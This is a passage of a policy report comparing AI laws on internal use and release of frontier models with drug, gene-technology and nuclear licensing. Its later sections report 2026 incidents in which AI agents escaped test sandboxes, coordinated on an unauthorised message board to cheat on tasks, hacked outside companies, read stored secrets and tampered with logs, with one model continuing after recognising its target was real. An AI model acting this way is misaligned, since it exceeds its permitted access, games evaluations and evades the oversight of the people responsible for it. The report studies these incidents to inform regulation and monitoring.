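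The other way is to read "commercial activity" broadly. The European Commission's guide to product rules explains the phrase as providing goods in a business-related context, and its guidelines on general-purpose models list use for internal processes as an example of "placing on the market". Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the words' natural meaning. It would also leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". But he also says that excluding internal general-purpose models, while covering internal systems built on more limited ones, would exempt the technology with the greater potential for harm.

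Opponents can point out that Article 2 applies both triggers to systems but only one to models, which suggests that legislators meant to treat the two differently. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo notes in a footnote that, under Recital 97, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model "for purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Anyone who relies on the recital to bring internal models within the Act has to accept this exemption too. A model that summarises staff meetings would probably be exempt, but one that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot, or helps to design its own successor, looks essential to a product. The recital therefore supports covering the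 kind of internal use that worries safety researchers most, though a recital can only help to interpret the Act's articles and cannot override them.

A company could also invoke the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because science must be the sole purpose of both developing and using the model. He borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas product-oriented research includes scaling up a factory process. By analogy, training a small model to deceive people so that researchers can study deception would be scientific research, while finding ways to train commercial models more efficiently would be product development.

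The analogy is useful but imperfect, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, so a project's size is a poor guide to whether it is scientific research. EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research, which suggests a wider exemption. A study of how a model reasons may also improve the next product, even if it was not meant to.

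The exemption for work before release protects companies less than it first appears to, because it ends when a company puts a system into service. If giving the assistant to the Dublin engineers counts as putting it into service, the exemption ends on the day they get it, and only the earlier training and testing remain outside the Act.

Pistillo concludes that the question is open, and Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested. The Act seems likely to cover an internal system that staff in the EU use for commercial work, and plausibly covers the model inside it. Coverage is doubtful if the company keeps both the model and its output out of the EU. An American developer could therefore avoid coverage, even under a broad reading of the Act, by reserving its most capable internal models for staff in the United States, at least until it released them in the EU.

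### A model from day 0 to day 300

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model and starts using it internally on day 0. Without changing the model, the company gives partners access on day 60, opens it to the public on day 90 and publishes the weights on day 300. The company is large enough for every law to apply, has signed the EU code, and has staff in California, New York and Dublin. One partner is European, and all the partners use the model mainly for their own business.

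The table is written as if the RAISE Act were already in force and Congress had passed the federal bill. The row for China applies if public access on day 90 includes mainland China.

| Law | Day 0: internal use | Day 60: partners | Day 90: public access | Day 300: open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The Act probably covers the system; whether it covers the model is disputed. Risk assessment under the code should have begun. | Model duties clearly apply. Detailed Model Report due. | No new placing on the market. | No new placing on the market. Model Report needs an update if its safety case no longer holds. |
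| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and incident reporting already apply. Summaries of internal-use risk go to the state. | Public transparency report due. | No new report for an unchanged model. | No new report for an unchanged model. |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, after registration with the state. | As in California. | As in California. | As in California. |
| Federal bill | Company must supply code, data and weights on request. | Deployment unlawful unless the company complies. | Same condition continues. | Same condition continues. |
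| China's 2023 measures | No duties. | No duties, unless the partners count as the public. | Rules for public services apply. | Rules apply to anyone who uses the weights to offer a public service. |

For most of these laws, day 60 matters more than day 90. Californians should be able to read a transparency report a month before they can try the model. But the company has some control over which date applies. If the partners' main task were to evaluate the model, the report would not be due until day 90. If no partner were in the EU, the company could also avoid clearly placing the model on the European market until day 90.

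Publishing the model on day 300 is irreversible, yet it triggers almost no new duties. The EU and the states define release mainly as the first supply of a model to an outsider, which happened eight months earlier. In California and New York, the company's safety framework should still cover the decision to publish, since anyone can now copy and modify the model. The EU code may require the company to review its safety case again. Neither requires a public body to decide separately whether the model should be published. The EU Act's exemption for free and open-source releases does not resolve the matter either, because it refers to AI systems and not to general-purpose models.

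A legislature that wanted companies to get permission before publishing a model's weights would need to require it specifically for that step. Otherwise a company could satisfy the law with a small, closely monitored release and later publish the same model's weights.

Much of the oversight in this example depends on the company releasing the model. If it stopped after day 0 and kept the model for itself, California and New York would still require regular summaries of any assessment of internal-use risk. The federal bill's ban would never apply, and the company's duties for the model under the EU Act would depend on how the dispute over recital 97 was resolved.

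### Cases that fall near the line

In the EU, a free pilot with one customer can count as placing a model on the market, even though the company may regard it as a test, because the AI Act's definition of placing on the market requires neither payment nor a minimum number of users. The Act allows real-world testing of AI systems without treating it as release, under certain conditions, but its definition of such testing does not mention general-purpose models.

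In California, whether giving a customer access to a model counts as release depends on the "primary purpose" of that access. A bank that uses the model to detect fraud and sends the developer occasional comments is mainly using it, while a red teamer who spends a month trying to make it misbehave is evaluating it. Many pilots will combine the two, and the developer has a reason to call them evaluations. Checking whether the customer relies on the model's output in its business would be easier than establishing why the developer granted access.

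Whether sharing a model with a subsidiary is a release depends on whether the subsidiary counts as an outsider. SB 53 combines the revenues of companies under common control to decide whether a developer is large, but it does not specify whether one of those companies is a "third party" when it receives a model from another. If it isn't, a conglomerate could use the model across dozens of businesses without publishing a transparency report. Under the EU Act, any "legal person" can be a provider or deployer, so a separately incorporated subsidiary appears to be a deployer in its own right.

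Treating companies under common control as a single company would stop a developer from changing its duties by reorganising. But this rule would not account for how many people a model affects. Kwon and Casper cite Elon Musk's plan to have the Grok model examine more than 100 million posts and videos a day and match them to users' interests. They present this as internal use, though the model would influence what a very large number of people see.

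Kwon and Casper therefore suggest tying duties to what a system does instead of what the company calls it. A duty could begin when the company relies on the system for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with reduced safeguards. Regulators would still depend on the company to report those facts. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might cover a harmless system with many users and miss a dangerous one with few.

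Continuous updates make it difficult to say when a model becomes a new one. SB 53 requires another transparency report for a "substantially modified version", and leaves each large developer to describe in its framework how it identifies one. The EU Act defines "substantial modification" for systems by reference to the requirements for high-risk uses, which helps little with general-purpose models. Under either law, a developer that compares each update only with the previous one could make many small changes without ever reaching the threshold. Comparing each update with the last assessed version would solve this problem, but the developer would still need to test often enough to notice the difference.

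Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, can also produce many versions of a model at once. Kwon and Casper warn that one internal system may split into variants that develop separately, so that an assessment of the original soon no longer describes any of them. SB 53 counts the computing power used in later fine-tuning towards the threshold for a frontier model, so a developer can't avoid the law by dividing training into stages.

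After day 300, outsiders can also fine-tune the published weights. SB 53 appears to treat a person as a frontier developer only if that person uses, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the law's threshold. Someone who removes the model's safeguards with less computing power than that would then have no duties under the law. The original developer must still report critical incidents involving "its frontier models", but the law does not specify whether these include a copy that an outsider has altered.

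## How medicine, gene technology and nuclear power separate the two stages

Governments already regulate medicines, genetically modified organisms and nuclear reactors in stages. They decide whether risky work may begin, and later whether the result may reach the public or go into operation. All three systems rely on approval regulation. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) defines this as a scheme in which a firm may not market, or sometimes even develop, a product until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

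The theory rests on the fact that a company knows more about its product than the government or buyers do. If it can't sell the product before approval, it has to produce evidence of safety and hand it over. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that the approval requirement gives drug makers a strong motive to obey the law, whereas rich technology firms treat fines as a routine expense. Salvador adds that approval suits industries where mistakes are intolerable and the regulator has few enough products to examine each one properly.

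Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They expected that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI because the product is hard to define, several parties may contribute to it, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms, and the risks can spread beyond the people who use it. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules might overcome some of these difficulties. Salvador cites them on the difficulty of listing every requirement a safe model must meet, but still considers approval promising because frontier models are few and developers build them in similar steps.

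### Medicines

American drug law developed in response to disasters. In 1937, Salvador recounts, a company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress ended this automatic approval in 1962 and required trials to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

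Today a company first needs permission when it plans to give a new drug to people. According to the AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*, its application must include the study design, animal test data, the lead investigator's qualifications and approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects people in trials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". For emergency research on patients who cannot consent, the company must instead wait for written authorisation.

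Drug trials usually have three phases, which can overlap under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* (1987). Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen closely monitored people, phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 may involve several thousand. The number of people taking the drug therefore grows only as evidence about it accumulates.

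To sell the drug, the company must then file another application with all its results. FDA experts have 6 to 10 months to decide, according to Salvador, and inspectors can check the company's data. The trials usually take years, so the official review is a small part of the wait. In the 1980s drug companies and patient advocates pressed the FDA to move faster. The agency created quicker routes, most of which accept a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory measurement, in place of direct evidence that patients feel better or live longer.

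The public has no formal say over whether a clinical trial begins, but researchers normally need informed consent from the participants, who bear the risk. Before deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA can consult an advisory committee at a meeting where members of the public may speak.

### Genetically modified organisms

European Union law on gene technology comes closest to the problem in AI because it has separate rules for containment and release. *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) governs "contained use", which means any use of genetically modified micro-organisms, including storage, transport and destruction, behind specific measures that limit their contact with people and the environment. *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) governs deliberate release, which means intentionally introducing a genetically modified organism into the environment without such measures. The containment directive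 covers only micro-organisms, including viruses and cells in culture, while the release directive also covers plants and animals.

Under these two definitions, a company that works with a modified microbe must either contain it or get permission to release it, apart from a few exempt techniques and organisms. This applies whether the company sells the microbe or only uses it internally. The AI laws discussed in the previous section instead depend mostly on whether an outsider receives the model, so they can leave internal use uncovered.

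#### Contained use

Before first using a laboratory or factory for such work, the user must notify a national authority. The user also assesses the risk of each activity and assigns it to one of four classes. If the class is in doubt, the stricter protective measures apply unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence to relax them.

After the first notification, class 1 work, which carries no or negligible risk, needs no further notification, but the user must keep its assessments for inspection. Class 2 work, which carries low risk, requires its own notification. It may begin at once if the site already has clearance for that class or a higher one, and otherwise after 45 days unless the authority objects. Class 3 and 4 work, which carries moderate or high risk, cannot start without written consent. The authority has 45 days to decide if the site already has clearance for that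 class, and 90 days if it does not. Time the authority spends waiting for more information or consulting the public does not count toward these limits.

Higher classes require more physical protection. A class 4 laboratory needs an airlock, filters on incoming and outgoing air, showers, and a window or another way to see the people inside. Workers must change all their clothes and shoes on the way in and out. A class 1 laboratory needs little more than an easily cleaned bench, suitable clothing and equipment for sterilising waste.

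The authority stays involved after it gives permission. The user must report any new information or change to the work that could significantly affect the risk, and the authority can then suspend or stop the work. The authority also carries out inspections, and the user must tell it about accidents immediately. If a failure could seriously endanger people outside the site, an emergency plan must be in place before work begins, and the authorities must publish information about it.

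Each member state decides whether to consult the public about contained use. But a company that files a notification may not claim confidentiality for the user's name, the location, the general characteristics of the organism, the class of work, the containment measures or the evaluation of foreseeable harm.

#### Deliberate release

biosafety.be's *EU regulatory framework* describes separate procedures for releasing a genetically modified organism in research trials and for selling it. A company that wants to plant a modified crop in a trial field must send the national authority a risk assessment and a monitoring plan. The authority has 90 days to reply, and the trial cannot begin without its written consent. Public consultation is compulsory for these trials, though it is optional for contained use.

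The company must apply again to sell the organism. One national authority assesses the application within 90 days, and the other member states and the European Commission then have 60 days to comment or object. The Commission publishes a summary, and the public has 30 days to comment. If objections remain, the decision moves to the European level. Consent lasts at most ten years before it needs renewal, and the company must monitor the organism after it goes on sale. Modified food, animal feed and medicines largely follow their own procedures.

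The recitals of the European Union's directive connect these stages through a "step by step" principle. A developer should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, moving on only if earlier results show that the next step is safe enough. Under the directive, a laboratory can also supply a modified microbe to another laboratory for contained use without this counting as placing it on the market. The recipient must also follow the containment rules.

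In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had operated a de facto moratorium on approvals of genetically modified products from June 1999 to August 2003, even though the law set deadlines for decisions. Deadlines cannot make governments decide when they disagree about whether a technology is acceptable at all.

### Nuclear reactors

Under Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, an American company traditionally needed two approvals from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating licence to run it. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the company must submit an environmental assessment and a safety analysis before building. The safety analysis includes the design, detailed information about the site and the plant's response to hypothetical accidents. NRC staff review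 the submission, and an independent committee of experts advises the commissioners.

The public has its strongest role at the construction permit stage. The NRC must hold a hearing before it issues the permit, and a board of one lawyer and two technical experts usually presides. Members of the public can make statements or ask to take part as full parties. When the company later applies to operate the plant, the NRC holds a hearing only if someone whose interests are affected requests one.

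A permit to build a nuclear plant does not allow the company to operate it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of construction permits*, the company must first submit a final safety analysis, and the commissioners must find that the final design gives "reasonable assurance" of public safety. The plant can also start gradually. In a contested case, the company may ask for permission to test the reactor at no more than 1% of full power, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

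Under this arrangement, regulators could grant a construction permit based on a preliminary design, which left some safety questions unresolved until the end of the process, according to Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan*. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, reports concern that a company might invest heavily in a plant and then fail to get a licence to run it.

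In 1989 the NRC therefore created a combined licence, under Part 52, that covers both construction and operation. The company provides essentially all the information needed for an operating licence before it builds. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the finished plant must pass, and the criteria for passing each. *Operation under a combined license*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to notify the NRC at least 270 days before it plans to load fuel, and the NRC to announce the intended operation at least 180 days before. People affected then have 60 days to request a hearing, but they can argue only about whether the plant meets the criteria. Opponents who want to dispute the design must do so before construction.

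Under an executive order of May 2025, the NRC should decide on new reactor licences within 18 months. Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that, according to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two new ones have entered commercial operation since. The order attributes this decline to the NRC's fees and long reviews, but these figures alone don't show how much was due to regulation and how much to construction costs or weak demand.

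Hearings are getting deadlines too. A rule for contested cases announced from 3 December 2026 puts most applications for new reactors on an 18-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Faster decisions still need qualified staff, and NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports. The two-step route has survived these changes. A new licensing framework that the NRC completed in March 2026 still offers a construction permit followed by an operating licence, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Construction permits*.

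### When no decision means yes

A regulator that misses a deadline still affects what the company may do, and the three systems handle this differently at different stages.

| Stage | If the authority makes no decision in time | The public's say |
|---|---|---|
| First trials of a medicine | The trial may begin after 30 days | None, but participants must normally consent |
| Sale of a medicine | No sale | Comments, if the FDA holds an advisory meeting |
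| Contained use, class 2 | Work may begin, after 45 days at a newly cleared site | Consultation optional |
| Contained use, classes 3 and 4 | Work may not begin | Consultation optional |
| Trial release of a modified organism | No release | Consultation compulsory |
| Sale of a modified organism | No sale | 30 days for comments |
| Reactor construction | No construction | Hearing compulsory |
| Reactor operation | No operation | Hearing on request |

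Companies may proceed without explicit approval only at limited stages, such as a small trial or low-risk laboratory work. None of the systems now lets them sell to the public or run a reactor without it, and Congress ended that option for medicines in 1962. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would instead let a developer release its model if reviewers miss their deadline. The best argument for this approach is the moratorium on modified organisms. A possible compromise is to allow a small, reversible release after a missed deadline, but never publication of a model's weights.

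### Where AI differs

A drug has a stable chemical composition, but developers update AI systems, and the same system can behave differently in different settings. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) concludes that researchers can still measure what an AI system does without knowing how it works, as they do with some drugs, but that the system's instability makes studies harder to design and their results harder to interpret.

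*FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) explains that the FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that contain AI, because it built its device rules for static products. One of the agency's answers is to approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device, so that the planned updates need no new application. That works best for products such as software that reads medical scans, where the manufacturer can predict how retraining will affect performance on one measurable task. The developer of a general-purpose model can't specify the model's future abilities as precisely. The rule for contained use, which requires a report whenever a change could significantly affect the risk, should be easier to apply to these models, provided somebody checks whether the developer is reporting enough.

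Gene technology and AI can both produce things that are copied after release. In 1937 FDA staff could travel the country and retrieve the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a microbe that reproduces or of published weights. A microbe still has to survive and spread, though, while a person can copy a file around the world in minutes at almost no cost.

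A hosted model fits neither of the European directives. Its weights are contained, as a microbe is in a laboratory, but millions of people can use the model and be harmed by how others use it. To decide which rules apply to AI, lawmakers have to consider both who can use a model and who can hold a copy of it, whereas for microbes they need to consider only containment.

Regulators also approve medicines for particular medical uses, and the NRC licenses a reactor for one job at a known site. A frontier model has no such limits, and it may not even be clear what a company is asking the regulator to approve. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that an unclear boundary between a model and the system around it can place duties on the wrong company or leave gaps in enforcement. Its definition of a model includes only the trained parameters and their architecture. A regulator who approved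 only those would not have examined the filters and tools that affect what users can do.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that it is better to regulate the firm than each model, because the firm's AI services are a kind of infrastructure that needs continual security. European rules on contained use suggest that a regulator can oversee both. Users must notify the regulator of the site and of the riskier activities there, and decisions about those activities are quicker if the site has already been cleared. An AI regulator could likewise inspect a company's security and procedures once in depth, then concentrate on what is new about each model. Licensing the firm would not be enough, because a well-run company can still build a model that is too dangerous to release.

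There is also no agreed result that an AI model must achieve. A cancer trial can measure how long patients live, and a reactor licence lists criteria for the finished plant. AI benchmarks are more like surrogate endpoints, except that researchers often have not established how closely a score predicts harm. This is the most serious difficulty for approval, because without a standard a regulator has no principled basis for approving or refusing a release. In June 2026 a former White House staffer predicted in *What Should Be Done* that the US government would refuse every request to release a frontier model to the general public until it had such a standard. The step-by-step principle can help by producing evidence, but someone still has to decide in advance which results would stop the next step.

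Finally, an AI model can do harm even when its developer tries to contain it. Dangerous microbes can escape too, which is why class 4 laboratories have airlocks, but microbes do not look for a way out, whereas AI models have broken out of test environments while pursuing a task. Models can also cause harm without escaping, because people use their output elsewhere. A drug company can make insulin with modified bacteria in a sealed tank and then purify it so that no bacteria reach the patient, but a developer cannot purify computer code in the same way if the model that wrote it has introduced a flaw. Containment rules for AI would therefore have to cover a model's output as well as the model itself.

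Salvador would require permission before training, mainly because thieves could steal a finished model even if its developer never released it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that danger can come from research as well as development, so even an approval scheme may not cover all of it. Salvador also considers secret internal use a major threat to enforcement. Drug makers are less tempted to avoid approval this way, because they have to sell medicines to earn back what they spent on them.

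### Which features transfer

The most useful feature of European gene law is that it has separate permissions for containment and release, with no gap between them. An AI law could copy this by requiring a developer to keep a powerful model under specified controls until it has permission to relax them. Internal use would then fall under the containment rules, regardless of whether the model counted as being on the market. The developer could also share the model with a trusted partner that accepted the same controls, much as laboratories exchange modified microbes, but would need a release permit before letting a partner use it freely.

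Risk classes should transfer to AI as well, so that regulators don't have to treat every training run like a class 4 pathogen. The rule that doubtful cases receive stricter protection is particularly valuable for AI, where doubt is common. It will also be expensive, because a developer that cannot prove a model harmless might have to contain it for a long time. The law would therefore need to specify what evidence is enough to move a model to a lower class.

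The combined nuclear licence is a poor model for AI, although it solves a problem that AI developers also face, which is spending heavily before they know whether they may release the result. The NRC can settle its criteria early because engineers build a reactor to a design, whereas a developer trains a model and then finds out what it can do. An authority could agree the tests and the standard of safety with a developer before training, as Salvador proposes to do during it, but a promise to permit release would mean little if the finished model had abilities that nobody had planned for. The older two-step system is safer for AI because it leaves the operating decision open. Under that system, though, a company may spend a fortune on something it is not allowed to use, which is what worried the nuclear industry.

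## Writing rules for development and internal use

An AI model can break into other people's computers while its developer is still testing it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2026, and rules that apply only from release did not help. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, can leave some safety questions until the operating licence, because a half-built reactor cannot melt down.

### What happened during tests in 2026

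In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One of them was mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well the model could hack and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Many copies of the model, known as agents, were working on separate tasks in sandboxes. They escaped and searched other companies' systems for the test answers. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated it.

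OpenAI had a warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed activity on the message board and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company connected its models to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

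Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. The models mostly believed their targets were part of the exercise, but one, Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that its target was real.

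OpenAI never planned to supply its research model to outsiders, so neither California's transparency report nor the EU code's Model Report would have been due. For a model that Anthropic later released, they would have been due only at launch. Ordinary law still applied, but inquiries under it start after the damage. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that California's attorney general announced an investigation.

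Companies also use unreleased models for AI research. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely late in its development, and the company reported that the model made them four times as productive on average, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Amodei has said that AI writes about 90% of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Kwon and Casper. These are the companies' own claims, and writing more code does not speed up research by the same proportion.

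Still, a model in this position can do damage that nobody outside would notice. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, put vulnerabilities into code or corrupt the training data of its successors. They also cite *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), which warns that a model might exploit its access to weights and training systems, and that a few insiders might gain great power from a system nobody else can see.

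### Why these rules are mostly continuous

A release happens on a known date, so reviewers can gather evidence beforehand and someone can approve or refuse it. That decision matters because a release is harder to undo than a test. Development consists of many smaller decisions, such as adding a tool, extending a training run or restarting a test after a fault. Kwon and Casper point out that a model may pass from experiments to work the company relies on without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. A single permission granted at the start would soon be out of date because the model would have changed.

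Rules for development therefore tend to be daily duties to contain the model, monitor it and report trouble. They can also be more lenient than release rules, because a company can suspend a training run and resume it later. But they are harder to enforce, because outsiders can see a product that was released in violation of a rule but can't see whether a company is neglecting its monitoring. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear regulators deal with this by placing inspectors at the plant with live access to monitoring data. No AI regulator in their comparison has anything similar.

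An outsider could still usefully be asked to approve some individual decisions before release, such as starting a very large training run, using a new model internally for the first time, or restarting a run after an incident.

### Knowing about a training run and keeping it contained

The least intrusive rule would make developers notify an authority before starting a large training run. The authority could then ask questions and check the notices against records of computing power, which OpenAI's leaders thought in 2023 might be possible to track. New York's register partly serves this purpose. Large developers must renew their entries every two years, according to Kwon and Casper, but the register identifies companies rather than training runs. California has no register.

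Notice of a training run reveals little about what the model will do. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a notice in May would have contained nothing alarming. The notice would also be commercially sensitive, since a leak could tell competitors about a new model long before launch. Notice is useful mainly because the other duties depend on it, since inspectors can only visit projects they know about.

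Security rules aim to stop thieves from taking a model before release. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But each company chooses its own standard of protection, and no independent body has to check it. Under the law's text on AGORA, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign government could steal a dangerous model, and the company would not have to file an incident report with the state until people were hurt or the damage became catastrophic.

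Axios reports that in the July attack, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Defences that concentrate on outside thieves and disloyal employees would miss an intrusion by the model itself.

A containment rule could require a developer to check every route to the internet before a test, watch the agents while they work, and give someone the authority to stop them. Anthropic acknowledges that the first two steps would have helped reveal its own problem sooner. It also concludes that contractors' test environments need the same protection as its own, and a law would have to state that requirement explicitly.

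After the attack, OpenAI adopted stricter rules for itself and now monitors the written reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during any training or test that involves tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call judged that the test did not need to stop. Under the new rule, doubt about a severe alert is enough to pause the activity. European gene law similarly applies stricter protection to doubtful cases.

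Containment can fail even when a company takes care. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents found unknown flaws. Developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it improved that monitoring using lessons from the breach, so the result is better evidence that the monitoring would catch a repeat than something new.

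Developers could also test models with their normal safeguards switched on. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. But these tests don't measure what a thief could do with stolen weights and the safeguards removed. Rules should allow tests without safeguards, but only under the strictest containment.

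The design of the test also matters. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task looks impossible.

### Reporting what goes wrong

California, New York and the EU code all require incident reports, but their deadlines differ. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York will allow 72 hours, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Reports there must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to IRMI, an insurance research organisation. Charnock and colleagues say the code's deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

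California's rule did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Most of the law's categories require actual harm, such as death or injury. Late amendments added this requirement to some of them, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

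KQED attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the law excludes only cases where a model deceives its developer during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, so the state might have treated the case as deception that undermined monitoring, though it would also have had to find that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The outside investigators did not publish their evidence until 16 days after the hearing.

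The EU code looks better suited to such a case. It requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches at any point in a model's life, even if they never release it, as Kwon and Casper explain. But the code would help only if the Act covered the research model.

A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, because staff who received reports of every stolen password would soon stop reading them carefully. The state could instead ask for a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its test environment, whether or not anyone is hurt. This rule would have covered OpenAI's case and all three of Anthropic's.

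It would not have brought Anthropic's cases to light by itself. The first happened in April, and the company found it in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. California's deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company does not have to report incidents if it never looks for them. The rules would therefore also need to require developers to keep records of their tests and review them.

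METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The public might still learn little, because California exempts incident reports from public records law and its emergency office will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027.

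Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to give monthly updates on any investigation. According to Kwon and Casper, the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A late amendment removed protection for contractors. An engineer who maintains ordinary servers might see the first signs of an escape and not be protected. The version of New York's act that Kwon and Casper read had no equivalent provisions.

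Protection from retaliation helps only if staff understand what they have seen. In May, an OpenAI team observed the message board, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know of it or grasp its significance. OpenAI's staff needed a clear rule about whom to tell more than protection from retaliation. The company has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

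### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work on a company's premises can check claims that a regulator would otherwise have to take on trust. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also carried out the first assessment of internal-use risk to cover several companies, examining the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

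The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the value and limits of this access, since outsiders learned much more about the agents' conduct than about the managers'. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI. The investigators established how the agents had cooperated, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what the report marks. But they examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded.

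OpenAI could set these terms because it had no obligation to give outsiders access. The agreements it signed in November with Apollo Research and others give broader access, but they are also private agreements. A law could let an authority appoint the evaluators, define the questions and receive the full report. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Evaluators would still need protection against becoming too close to a company whose staff they work beside every day.

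SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required leading developers to undergo an outside audit every year. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the July attack. Nobody can test that claim, and an annual audit could easily have missed a problem that grew from a first message to an attack in two months.

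### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. If a safety case were a condition of training, the developer would have to make the argument before starting a run and stop the run if one of the argument's assumptions failed.

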